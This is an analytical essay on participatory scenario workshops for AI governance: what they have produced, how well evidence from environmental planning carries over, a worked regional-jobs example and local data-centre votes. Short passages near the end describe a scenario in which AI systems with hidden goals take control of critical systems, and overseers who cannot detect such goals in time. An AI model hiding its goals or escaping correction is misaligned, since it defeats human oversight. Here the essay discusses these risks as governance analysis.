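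Some American participants opposed giving the government stakes in AI companies, and the global groups objected most to pausing AI agents already in use so that someone could review their effects. Many participants worried that the proposals they had discussed might be too small for the "Fast" future. Starting from a prepared list may have contributed to this, because editing a proposal is easier than thinking of a bolder one.

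Partnership on AI describes the results as a snapshot, not final recommendations. It planned a report on the scenarios for autumn 2026 and another on the recommendations after more consultation. It mentions no commitment from any company, union or government. The meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people speak freely but hides which company or union supported what, and this makes the workshop's influence harder to trace. The organisation does report that the US Department of Labor used its earlier guidelines on sharing AI's benefits as a "north star" in 2024.

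### Backcasting from somebody else's utopia

RAND, an American research organisation, and the Long Run Institute tried something closer to true backcasting in Washington in June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which piloted a method that combines backcasting with history. The twelve participants, who met for seven hours, included business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with one of the two organisers.

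Participants in a backcasting exercise usually share a goal or write their own vision. This group had no time to write one, and its members had given little thought to what human flourishing with AI might look like, so the organisers provided two visions of 2045. That lack of thought is striking in a group of senior people interested in technology policy, and it supports MacAskill's complaint about the void.

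The first vision, "Rising Choir", came from a contest run by Existential Hope, a Foresight Institute project, in which people early in their AI careers wrote hopeful futures. RAND staff edited the entry with ChatGPT's help. In it, humanoid robots outnumber people two to one and do more than 95% of daily tasks, and an open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers billions of people's opinions so that they can govern themselves directly. RAND staff wrote the second, "The Singularis", as a less decentralised alternative. In it, people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week.

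The participants split into two groups, one for each vision. The organisers asked them to imagine that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how, to most people's surprise, AI had made the world flourish. They also asked what had happened between 2025 and 2030, and which surprises had helped or got in the way. A journalist then interviewed a member of each group as if the book were real. Over lunch, historians presented three case studies: machines that displaced workers, the booms and busts that followed inventions such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th century. In the afternoon the groups revised their stories.

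The "Rising Choir" group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario instead of explaining how it came about. Participants doubted that a tool like V.O.I.C.E. would give enough weight to expert knowledge, and pointed out that new technology has not always raised productivity. They had good reason to be suspicious, since the scenario has the world economy growing twentyfold by 2045, which would take about 16% growth a year for two decades.

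The "Singularis" group got further. In its story, which is plausible, patients demand AI implants for chronic illnesses, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually turn into enhancements that healthy people want. The story raised questions that a regulator could work on now: who decides where treatment ends, who gets an enhancement first, and what happens if it makes someone a better criminal.

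In broader discussions after lunch, one group considered whether 20th-century institutions would need rebuilding, and the other how governments could regulate AI when large companies have most of the expertise. The day ended with policy themes too general to help anyone choose between two bills, such as more flexible regulation, new approaches to monopoly and more international cooperation.

Lempert and colleagues think the history helped to widen the discussion. It may have, but the groups had also had a morning to voice their objections, so a second session might have been broader even without the history. The organisers did no formal evaluation. They suggest that future organisers survey participants before and after, and compare workshops that use the case studies with workshops that don't, which would be a much better test of whether the history helps.

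It also isn't always clear whose views the proceedings contain. A passage about the discussions uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to show that useful AI may need less capital than people thought. DeepSeek became widely known for this only in early 2025, more than six months after the workshop, so the writers may have added the example later.

RAND was testing a method, so the event was not meant to produce a decision and did not lead to one. For similar events, Lempert and colleagues would add more data, let participants write the scenarios even if that takes two days, and invite a wider range of people, including ordinary citizens and marginalised communities.

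### More experts, more scenarios

Other workshops have followed a similar pattern. *Conference Report* describes Threshold 2030, a two-day meeting in Boston in October 2024 where 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters wrote about the economic effects of three levels of AI capability. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a meeting of more than 40 specialists at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, apparently separate from the one in July. They discussed a scenario for 2030 in which growth has nearly doubled but underemployment has risen from 8% to 14%, and predicted that reskilling would not be enough.

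These meetings were mainly about what could happen. Some years earlier, the World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* drew on workshops and interviews with more than 150 "thought leaders" and aimed to start a discussion about which economic futures people want. That discussion had not spread far by 2024, if RAND's dozen participants are typical.

Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a somewhat broader group. Faith communities and labour advocates joined policymakers, technologists and national security experts for three days of conversation, scenario exercises and simulations. This is an improvement, but labour advocates still speak for other people as part of their job.

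### When participants write the futures

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a workshop where participants had much more freedom. The workshop was about openness in AI, or how far developers should publish the data, code and trained models behind their systems. The organisers invited 88 people, chosen with advice from a steering committee, and 12 more whom others had nominated. Seventy-five registered: 41 academics, 15 people from civil society, 11 from industry, seven from government and one from a foundation. Most were based in the United States.

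After a day of talks, the participants spent the second day in fixed groups of seven to nine. Each group first described the world it wanted in ten years and what AI would do in it. The groups then proposed actions to achieve their visions and listed what researchers still needed to find out. Smith and colleagues combined the groups' visions into one, in which everyone has the means to live a dignified life and AI is a shared resource that serves justice, democracy, personal agency and the environment.

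Like Governor Kitzhaber's order for the Willamette, this vision would offend few people and settle few arguments. The disagreements appeared when participants moved on to actions. Smith and colleagues sort them into four questions:

- Is openness a goal in itself, or a means to other goals such as equality?
- Is it enough to publish more models, or must people also have the skills and computing power to use them?
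- Should the law require openness, or should it depend on the case?
- Does openness spread power by itself, or only if communities also help to build and govern the systems?

Some of the proposals contradict each other. One group declared openness "compulsory" and also wanted models "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". The list of actions includes both legal protection for people who release open models and liability for the harm those models foreseeably cause. A legislator deciding whether companies must publish their training data could not work out how to vote from the shared vision, although she could at least use the four questions to understand what the vote was about.

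Showing the conflict is more honest than presenting a single vision that hides it. Smith and colleagues say they designed the workshop not to seek consensus, though they write that they had initially expected participants to converge. They found the tensions mostly by noticing incompatible proposals afterwards rather than hearing people argue. Participants therefore never had to say which side they would give up, and the workshop didn't rank the actions it produced.

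A few of the actions are specific enough to use. The best is for governments to require open data standards, documentation and environmental disclosures when they buy AI systems, with exceptions where openness could endanger vulnerable groups. The global groups at the July workshop in Washington also chose public procurement, though with different conditions. This agreement between separate workshops is mildly encouraging, but it is not strong evidence, because the same sort of people attend both kinds of event.

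The paper does not report any decisions that followed the exercise. Its 23 authors include people who work for Mozilla, the Open Source Initiative and the State of California, so the ideas could reach those organisations without anyone recording it.

A much smaller workshop at SCRIPTS, a research cluster in Berlin, shows how quickly a group can produce a positive vision. Three groups of five each wrote a scenario for the next ten years, one dystopian, one utopian and one ambivalent. Isabella Hermann, one of three science fiction experts who took part, guided the utopian group and describes the workshop in a short essay, *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026). She says the participants were very different people but doesn't explain how the organisers chose them.

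Hermann began as a sceptic because positive visions at earlier workshops had often been clichés, such as flying cars and household robots, or had depended on well-informed people automatically making the right decisions. This group started by listing the uses of AI its members wanted, including fairer healthcare, more time for discussion in schools, and digital assistants that help people deal with public offices. Then they drew a typical day for a teenager called Kai. AI stays mostly in the background of the story, which is about friendships, learning and taking part in public life.

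Following one person, Kai, through a day is a good way to avoid the household robots, because the group has to think about whom Kai meets and what Kai does all morning. It also makes it easy to omit who pays. The group's most usable idea was a ban on business models whose algorithms encourage social division, but the group would have needed far more than an hour to work out how a regulator could recognise such a business model.

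The workshop lasted three hours, including one hour for building the scenarios. Everyone was enthusiastic, and one man said he had never before thought so positively about the future. This is evidence that the exercise can move people, but it comes from the facilitator's own account, which mentions no follow-up like the one in Mali.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has used contests instead of workshops. In 2022 it held a worldbuilding competition, in which entrants invented detailed futures and roadmaps to them, and a screenwriting competition for series set in a positive future. The institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* also lists a two-day hackathon in 2024 on institutions for safe AI, a podcast about imagined worlds in 2045, a course in worldbuilding and backcasting, a website with 13 good and bad scenarios,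 and AI Pathways.

People choose whether to enter a contest, so a student can take part without knowing anyone at RAND, but only people with free time and some confidence in their writing will enter. Judges then decide which futures the public hears about. Entrants don't have to agree with anyone, which makes their stories more distinctive but leaves out the bargaining that a shared vision needs.

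The institute hopes the winning worlds will inspire real projects, but it doesn't report that any have. The clearest example of a contest entry reaching a wider audience comes from the Foresight Institute's separate competition. "Rising Choir" came from a group of young professionals, and two former members of Congress later took part in a day of discussion about it. They didn't adopt it, but few other visions in this field have been discussed so thoroughly by people outside it.

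### Who gets to write scenarios in computing research?

These exercises might be unusual. A broader review, *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), searched the main computing society's digital library for papers from the past ten years that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies, and found 59. Twenty-one were mainly about AI, and all but one of those came out in 2022 or later.

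Only three of the 59 involved nobody except the authors. The reviewers sorted the other 56 by how much power participants had.

| Level | What participants do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rate or comment on finished scenarios | 21 |
| Include | Change scenarios that researchers wrote | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the whole process with the researchers and control the outcome | 5 |

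Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 "consult" papers, while non-experts alone wrote them in all five "own" papers. In one of these five, members of an Indigenous community in Namibia and Angola walked through their surroundings together and discussed what green energy could do for them. In another, young Black adults designed the futures they imagined.

Researchers know how to run a bottom-up exercise, but they have seldom run one about AI. Twelve of the 59 papers reviewed set out to help marginalised groups imagine the future of technology, and only one of the 12 focused on AI. AI was much more common among papers that gathered people's needs and values. The reviewers found that papers with this purpose tended to use the weakest form of participation.

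Barnett and colleagues also found that computing researchers mostly use scenarios to improve a technology. People outside computing often use them to test policies, and Barnett and colleagues recommend doing more of this. Their review covers a single library and excludes short papers and workshop proposals, so it would have missed most of the events in Washington. It measures how much power participants had over the scenarios, but not whether the scenarios had any effect.

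### Who chooses the participants, and when?

The best-known figures on participation in AI projects have become garbled through repetition. *Negotiating AI Boundaries Through Participatory Futuring* (Thys, Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues, 2026) cites three percentages from a survey of 80 projects. These differ from the numbers in the original survey, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023). They match a later summary by two of the original researchers, also titled *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Yang and Delgado, 2024), except that Thys and colleagues give one percentage a new meaning.

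| Finding | Thys and colleagues | Yang and Delgado | Delgado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project leaders chose the participants | 94% | 94% | 74 of 80 (92.5%) |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 5% | 5% | None |
| What the 85% refers to | Participation that began after the system's scope was fixed | Projects that asked for preferences | Projects that asked for preferences (68 of 80) |

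The difference between 92.5% and 94% hardly matters, but the one between 5% and none is more important, and the 2024 summary doesn't explain it. The original paper explains its figure by noting that the researchers had defined everything in the sample as an AI project from the start, so "no AI" was never an option.

Even without the 85% figure, the original paper supports the claim that people are usually brought in late. Delgado and colleagues write that participation mostly happened after a system's scope and purpose were settled. Only eight of the 80 projects involved people to shape that purpose. Of the 68 that asked for preferences, 57 did so just once, and only three of the 80 kept community members involved from beginning to end. All 80 let people influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model.

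Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) also say in *Participatory AI* that most participation happens after the main design decisions, but they cite earlier research for this and did not measure it themselves.

The 12 researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed were often unhappy with this. They blamed company targets, short grants, academic deadlines and laws about who may take part. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Another regretted starting with the people who were easiest to contact and leaving out those the system was supposed to help. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) also point out in *RelAItionship Building* that finding and reaching the right people is a practical problem even for researchers who want to involve them properly.

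Earlier involvement doesn't guarantee results. *Come to us first* (2024) reports interviews with 16 members of community organisations that had worked with AI teams on socially useful projects. Only two of the 14 projects produced a system that anyone used. Many members had expected a working product, and funders' priorities and other partners' goals often displaced their own. They still believed in the projects' potential, which is another reason not to judge an exercise by how its participants feel about it.

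Thys and colleagues propose a method that would let participants reject uses of AI. Participants would first map how things work now, then react to four quite different futures, identify what kind of disagreement they have, and sort possible uses of AI into permitted, conditional and prohibited. In their example, a university might permit AI to grade multiple-choice tests, allow it to suggest feedback on essays if a teacher checks it, and record a disagreement about final grades. That is specific enough for a university to act on. But the university is hypothetical and the paper reports no trial of the method, so it is unclear whether a real university would accept the prohibitions.

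### Do exercises that collect preferences change more?

Most of the 80 projects asked people what they wanted from a system that someone had already decided to build. In scenario work, people have to imagine how a whole society would fit together. Asking about preferences can still produce something a company can use immediately, because the question is narrower.

The clearest example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, proposed rules for a chatbot online and voted on each other's suggestions. The organisers turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and Anthropic trained an experimental model to follow it. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for people with disabilities,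 to its existing constitution.

One principle is a small result from 1,000 people, but it is a documented change in a product, which none of the scenario workshops can show. This is probably because Anthropic both consulted the public and controlled the product, so it didn't have to persuade a ministry or wait for a law. But it could also ignore whatever it disliked, and the public had no say in whether it should build more powerful models. Delgado and colleagues' interviewees likewise said that people can often discuss how an organisation will use AI, but not whether it will.

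Citizens' assemblies can take on those larger questions, but they usually have less direct control. In 2024, for example, Belgium asked a panel of 60 randomly selected people for their views on Europe's AI policy. Ministers can set such advice aside, just as they can with advice from a scenario workshop, so collecting preferences does not always work better. When it does, the advantage seems to come from a decision-maker who wants an answer to a narrow question.

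Non-participatory scenarios from Britain's Government Office for Science provide some support for this. Its staff build AI scenarios from research and expert judgement for use inside government. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* reports that officials have used the previous set, from 2023, "widely across government". The office is judging its own work, and "used" could mean anything from informing a budget to appearing on a slide, but these scenarios seem to have found more official users than any of the participatory ones. They contain no vision of what the public wants, because that was not their purpose.

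In the table, "bottom-up" means that participants, not organisers, decided what the future or the rules should contain.

| Exercise | Bottom-up? | Positive vision? | Did it change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI and Windfall Trust, 2026 | Partly: leaders edited a prepared list | No: two possible futures and a list of proposals | No decision reported; further reports planned |
| RAND and Long Run Institute, 2024 | No: organisers supplied both visions | Yes, but participants didn't write it | No decision reported; lessons for later workshops |
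| Openness workshop, published 2026 | Mostly: participants wrote the visions, but organisers invited and combined | Yes, though a vague one | No decision reported |
| SCRIPTS utopian group, 2026 | Yes, within a group of five | Yes: a day in Kai's life | One participant's outlook, by the facilitator's account |
| Future of Life Institute worldbuilding contest, 2022 | Yes for entrants; judges chose the winners | Yes, many separate ones | No effect reported |
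| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Partly: the public wrote and voted on rules, and Anthropic decided what to use | No: rules for a chatbot | Yes: one principle in the Claude 3 constitution |
| GO-Science scenarios, 2023 and 2026 | No: experts wrote them | No | Wide use of the 2023 set in government, by its own account |

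## How far does the environmental evidence apply to AI?

The exercises on AI have changed few decisions so far, and research on computing more generally doesn't fill the gap. In the review by Barnett and colleagues, only 20 of the 59 papers produced their scenarios in a workshop at all. The case for using these methods on AI therefore rests mainly on the environmental record. It is an argument by analogy:

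1. Participatory scenario methods have helped people deal with environmental problems that were uncertain and contested.
2. The AI transition is uncertain and contested.
3. So the methods should help people deal with the AI transition.

The first premise is partly true. There is fairly good evidence that participatory scenario exercises help people make contacts and learn, weaker evidence that they affect plans, and very little evidence that they affect laws or budgets. Most of this evidence concerns exploratory scenarios and policy tests, not positive visions.

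Vervoort and colleagues describe one of the more hopeful cases for visions, a role-playing game that researchers ran in Kyoto in 2018 and 2019. People from the local food system sat on an imaginary food policy council, a body that gives farmers, shops and residents a part in a city's decisions about food. They combined seeds into projects with budgets, and the organisers then exposed each project to unexpected events and estimated its chance of success. Participants reported more interest in a real council in surveys afterwards, and people began to organise one. But the researchers had proposed the council themselves and already had close ties with food groups in the city, so those ties may have mattered more than the game.

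The second premise is true. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which about 58% of AI experts but only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, the figure was 70%.

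AI and environmental problems are both uncertain and contested, but that isn't enough to show that the same methods would suit both. Wars are uncertain and contested too, and few people would recommend a Futures Wheel for them. The environmental evidence applies to AI only if AI shares the features that made workshops useful in the environmental cases. Participants in those cases shared a place, had some experience of the problem, and could point to existing projects that dealt with it. Some authority could act on what they said, and there was time to use the results. AI differs in all of these respects, though some of the differences matter less than they seem to.

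### A technology without a river basin

Everyone in the Willamette basin lives with the same rivers, and scientists could map the whole basin. AI has no such geographic boundary, since a company can train a model in Texas and a bank in Manila can use it to replace clerks whom officials in Texas know nothing about.

AI's effects still occur in particular places. In March 2025, more than 60 people in the Liverpool City Region, in north-west England, took part in a residents' assembly to help build a regional charter on data and AI (*From the people, for the community*, 2025). The assembly was not a scenario exercise, but it shows that organisers can limit a question about AI to a local area.

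This reply works for anything a region controls. A regional government could treat AI's abilities as Dutch water planners treat the climate, and write its vision about things it can change, such as training, housing and its own hiring. But this offers little help to someone who wants to know how powerful AI systems should become, because no region decides that.

### Who can act on the answer?

In Honduras, the agriculture ministry was writing the strategy, wanted criticism of it and could change it. By contrast, a few companies and rival governments make the most important choices about AI. GO-Science expects the market for the most advanced systems to remain highly concentrated until 2030. The companies in that market don't need the agreement of workshop participants, and a government afraid of falling behind may not want to hear that its citizens would rather go slower.

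Environmental workshops have also had to deal with powerful companies and with rivers that cross borders. The concentration of AI in a few companies can even help, because a single company is easier to reach than thousands of farmers. It helped when Anthropic consulted the public about its chatbot. Governments still have many ordinary powers that affect AI, including taxes, employment law, planning permission and public procurement.

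Organisers could therefore start with one of these powers and find the official who holds it. However, Vervoort and colleagues say that CCAFS achieved policy changes by keeping as close as possible to national governments' needs and timing, and that this may have left less room for critical voices. With AI, the same approach could lead to many workshops on how a council should use chatbots and none on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

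### Scenarios that go out of date

A workshop about a forest can take a year because a forest planted today will still be growing in 2060, but AI can change a great deal within a year. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worked on a set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 with feedback from 20 experts. It warns that even one or two months can substantially change the projected course of AI. It had to update its scenarios before it finished them, partly because Chinese developers had released strong models that anyone could download.

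The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which contains the first set, includes a study of what members of the public thought of them. So readers had about 14 months to use the public's views before GO-Science replaced the scenarios. According to GO-Science, the length of software tasks that the best AI systems could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

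But the update also shows that some of the work lasts. GO-Science rewrote all the evidence and stories, yet it decided that the uncertainties it had identified in 2023 were still broadly the right ones. They include how fast AI improves, who has access to it, how secure it is and how well countries cooperate. The main change was to separate job losses from how widely people use AI. A workshop could concentrate on uncertainties like these, which go out of date slowly, and have someone update the facts every six months.

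Language models can speed up the writing, as in the Borås workshop run by Persson and colleagues, but writing is rarely the slowest part. Organisers still have to find participants, gain officials' trust and wait for the next budget.

### Who can judge what is plausible?

The speed of AI progress also makes it harder to check whether a vision is plausible, because people judge plausibility by their sense of what could happen, and that sense has been poor for AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

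Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but often still too low. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

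Suppose a participant in a workshop on the future of universities had suggested in early 2025 that AI would solve such a problem within two years. The group would probably have dismissed this as science fiction, and most experts in the room would have agreed.

The public has also been slow to change its mind. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The average answer rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but only 0.07 among the public. In the second survey, the public's median forecast was that the best AI would be able to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, a mark that a model had already passed before the survey closed.

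This is a problem for methods meant to involve the public. Inviting better forecasters would not solve it, since superforecasters made the same mistake. Company leaders have the best record of the groups Todd compared, but they have the most to gain if people believe them.

Citizens can still say useful things about what is plausible. Most of Todd's comparisons concern test scores and revenue. Most forecasters also expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and Todd says they were right. A nurse who cannot predict how good AI will be at mathematics in 2030 may still know better than an AI researcher why her hospital needs four years to replace its record system.

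Organisers should therefore set the assumptions about what AI can do, and let participants judge how employers, officials and families would respond. At least one assumption should have AI advancing faster than most participants expect, and the group should not be allowed to vote any of the assumptions out. Participants would have good grounds to reject a vision that depends on every company sharing its profits voluntarily, but much weaker grounds to reject one because it has AI designing most new drugs by 2032. They should also be suspicious of visions that depend on AI staying weak, such as one in which a person checks every document that a machine writes.

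Past underestimates don't make every bold claim plausible. The record covers only eighteen months, and Todd chose which forecasts to include. That selection doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three other tests. But the next error could be an overestimate, and Todd's forecast of AI companies' 2026 revenue may be too high.

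Vervoort and colleagues go further and say that plausibility depends completely on who is reading the story. In their experience, people are best at convincing themselves, so they suggest letting participants rewrite a vision with themselves in it. This is probably a good way to win support for a vision but a poor way to check it, since people can also convince themselves of false things.

### Few precedents and few seeds

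People thinking about superintelligence have no past experience of it to draw on, whereas farmers on a floodplain have seen floods. CFG thinks the pace and uncertainty of AI development limit how much people can learn from historical analogies.

People can still discuss a technology they have never encountered. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) describes a British citizens' panel on a technique that uses fibre-optic cables to detect vibrations, such as those from traffic. After learning how it worked, participants built scenarios by crossing a question about the technology with one about society. In Hampshire, for example, they crossed how long the data would be stored with how accountable government surveillance would be. People can have opinions on both questions without understanding optics. Other scenarios involved health, sleep and life expectancy.

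This is only a partial reply. Engineers understand how the cables work and can predict what they will do next year. They can't yet understand or predict the most advanced AI systems as well, and a participant can't tell from her experience of being watched whether such a system would obey its owners.

The seeds method has a similar difficulty, because there are few working examples of a society that has adjusted to advanced AI. The players in Kyoto used seeds from other parts of Japan and from abroad as well as local ones. A workshop on AI could similarly borrow seeds from other subjects. For example, towns that lost a steelworks had to find new work for thousands of people at once, and retired people know a lot about living without a job. Such seeds are more useful for imagining life with AI than for working out how to control it.

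### An illustration: a region that is losing office jobs

The following region is imaginary, and so are its figures. Only the scenarios in the stress test are real, and they come from GO-Science.

The regional government has £60 million to spend over three years on people who lose their jobs to AI. Many residents work in insurance, call centres and accounting. Officials have two proposals. One would spend £25 million on a new training campus and the rest on income support. The other would combine income support with short courses at existing colleges. The regional parliament votes in November.

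The organisers invite 30 people. Ten have lost an office job or expect to lose one. The others include employers, union officials, college staff, a debt adviser, a care-home manager and the finance official who will draft the budget. Several school leavers also take part, because AI may mean that employers never advertise jobs young people would have taken. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expect large technology companies to keep hiring few beginners, and that some of these experts see AI as a cause. An AI specialist answers questions but does not vote.

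Before the first session, the government promises to reply in writing to every recommendation before the November vote. *Citizens assemblies deliberative democracy and neighbourhood governance*, from Britain's Centre for Governance and Scrutiny, warns that an unclear link between participation and decisions can undermine trust. It estimates that a full citizens' assembly costs a local authority around £100,000. This workshop might cost about the same, less than 0.2% of the fund.

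The organisers don't show the GO-Science scenarios yet, because Vervoort and colleagues advise groups to work out what they want before they test it. Participants begin with three seeds: an insurer that cut everyone's hours instead of dismissing a third of its staff, a college that pays adults a wage while they train, and a home-care cooperative started by former clerks. They imagine that each has become normal and trace the consequences. If everyone worked shorter hours, for instance, more parents could collect their children from school, but some people on low wages could no longer pay the rent.

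From this they write a vision for 2035. In it, anyone in the region who loses a job to AI, or can't find a first job because of it, gets an offer of decent work, paid training or paid community work within three months, and nobody loses their home while they wait. The finance official asks what the group would give up for this. After an argument, most participants agree to end the region's grants to companies that move their offices there. Two employers disagree, and the organisers record their reasons.

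The group then works backwards:

- By 2035, everyone who qualifies gets an offer within three months.
- By 2032, the national government pays part of the cost, because the region has no power to tax AI companies' profits.
- By 2029, the scheme covers the whole region, and colleges and care providers have enough places.
- In 2027, two towns try the scheme, and employers that receive public money start giving 90 days' notice before they replace staff with AI.

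Now the organisers bring out the scenarios. GO-Science wrote them without assuming any response from the British government, so that officials could test policies against them. The finance official estimates that helping one person costs £15,000, so the fund could help 4,000 people without the campus but only about 2,300 with it.

| Scenario for 2030 | What happens to jobs, according to GO-Science | What happens to the imaginary plan |
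|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Losses are mostly in junior, routine roles, and people who change careers often take large pay cuts | About 3,000 people need help, which costs £45 million. The fund is large enough without the campus. |
| Open Frontier | Losses are considerable and growth is modest | The fund runs out in the third year. |
| Augmented Growth | Some people lose their jobs, but the economy booms and many new roles appear | Training is worth most here, and the campus would probably pay for itself. |
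| Transformation Economy | Large numbers of office workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad | 40,000 people need help, which costs £600 million, or ten times the fund. |
| Take-Off | Losses are widespread, and AI systems with hidden goals have significant control over critical systems | The plan fails, and jobs are no longer the region's most urgent problem. |

The campus makes sense in only one of the five scenarios, and the region could not easily get its money back in the others. The participants therefore recommend the second proposal, with £35 million for income support, £10 million for short courses and £15 million in reserve. The region would release the reserve if the number of office workers claiming support stayed above an agreed level for six months. The participants also want the region to seek a national guarantee now, because it will be too late to negotiate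 one by the time 40,000 people need help.

A competent finance department might have rejected the campus without any workshop. Participants would have to contribute things the department didn't know. A 50-year-old claims handler might explain that she won't spend a year training for a job she expects AI to take next, and the care-home manager might say that she can't fill her vacancies at the wages she can afford. The group also decided to give up the grants, a choice that calculation alone couldn't settle. The example shows that an AI question can go through every step and end at a budget vote, but not that a real parliament would follow the advice.

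### The same steps for superintelligence

The steps work much less well for the question of who should control superintelligent systems. Finding participants would be hard but possible. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers five templates for bringing citizens around the world into decisions about AI. An organiser could draw several hundred people by lot from every continent. Involving anyone with the power to act would be much harder. Officials from Washington and Beijing might come, but they would be unlikely to discuss their real intentions in front of each other.

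Exploratory scenarios for AI already exist, including the five in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, each with two endings. They differ in whether AI improves quickly or gradually, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete, which directly affects who would have control. Seeds are scarcer. International inspection of nuclear sites is one, but nuclear inspectors have never had to check a system more intelligent than they are. Participants could probably still write a vision, or several if they disagreed. They could also leave the final destination open, as viatopia does.

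The exercise starts to fail when the group works backwards. In the imaginary region, one government could take the first step by itself, but with AI almost every step depends on a rival taking one at the same time, and both would have reasons to cheat. The steps also need time between them, but in GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, the leading AI systems begin to outperform experts at nearly all intellectual work in 2029 and already have significant control over critical systems by 2030.

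The stress test fails for a different reason when applied to AI. The region could count claims, see that its plan was going wrong and release the reserve. An international body might not notice that a superintelligent system had goals of its own until it had lost the power to correct them. Participants can't settle by discussion whether a system would hide its goals, and experts can't currently tell them.

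The last step is missing because there is no vote in November and nobody has a duty to reply. Citizens could still inform smaller decisions that lead up to the large one. For example, a parliament has to decide how much secrecy to accept from AI companies, and a government has to decide whether to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. A workshop on either decision could address its findings to the body responsible, but it would leave the original question open.

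### Data centres: global companies and local permits

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, fall between these two cases. Global companies want them, but each one needs land, water, electricity and usually a local permit.

On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns decided whether to restrict data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, though other counts differ slightly. In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, McCauley (2026) covers the whole year up to 13 November and finds that 46 of the 47 results limited development.

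Ohio had 21 of the 41 data centre measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Granville and Urbana banned data centres outright, while Defiance and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Several of the Ohio measures passed with over 70% of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Nationally, citizens rather than officials introduced more than half of the initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

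The environmental evidence applies almost directly to these decisions because they are environmental decisions. Residents know the place and the river, and a council or the voters can say no. The votes also changed the rules in many towns, which the scenario workshops on AI have not done.

However, a ballot usually offers only two answers. Trapnell lists jobs, investment and property tax among the benefits of data centres, and noise, land and the demand for water and electricity among voters' worries. Someone in Granville might accept a data centre if its operator paid for the power lines and built it away from the school, but could not say so by voting for or against a ban. Workshop participants could turn such views into a list of conditions and check whether those conditions would still protect the town if the operator went bankrupt. The town could then vote on the conditions.

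Such a workshop could easily come too late. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one town where the industry won, a developer had already been building a data centre for more than a year when the town voted. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* that 325 of the 430 votes went against a charter change that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for industrial projects. Voters therefore rejected a procedure, which isn't quite the same as welcoming data centres.

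Harwood's mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer in July 2025. Construction began that September, and the resident who led the campaign for the measure says people heard about the project only about three weeks before. The developer told Rogelberg that it holds town halls, public forums and individual meetings before it builds, and that this goes well beyond what the law requires. Both accounts could be true, but residents can't compare futures for a site while their mayor has to keep the project secret.

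The best time for a workshop is therefore before a developer arrives. Ruddock notes that some of the Ohio votes were pre-emptive, so residents can take an interest that early. A temporary ban could also give residents time for a workshop. McCauley reports that Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium, which would be long enough for residents to decide what they want from any future developer.

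Small towns would struggle to pay for an assembly. Harwood has about 940 people, so a £100,000 assembly would cost more than £100 per resident. A county or state could pay for a smaller exercise covering several towns. Developers could easily afford to fund one, but residents would have good reason to distrust the result.

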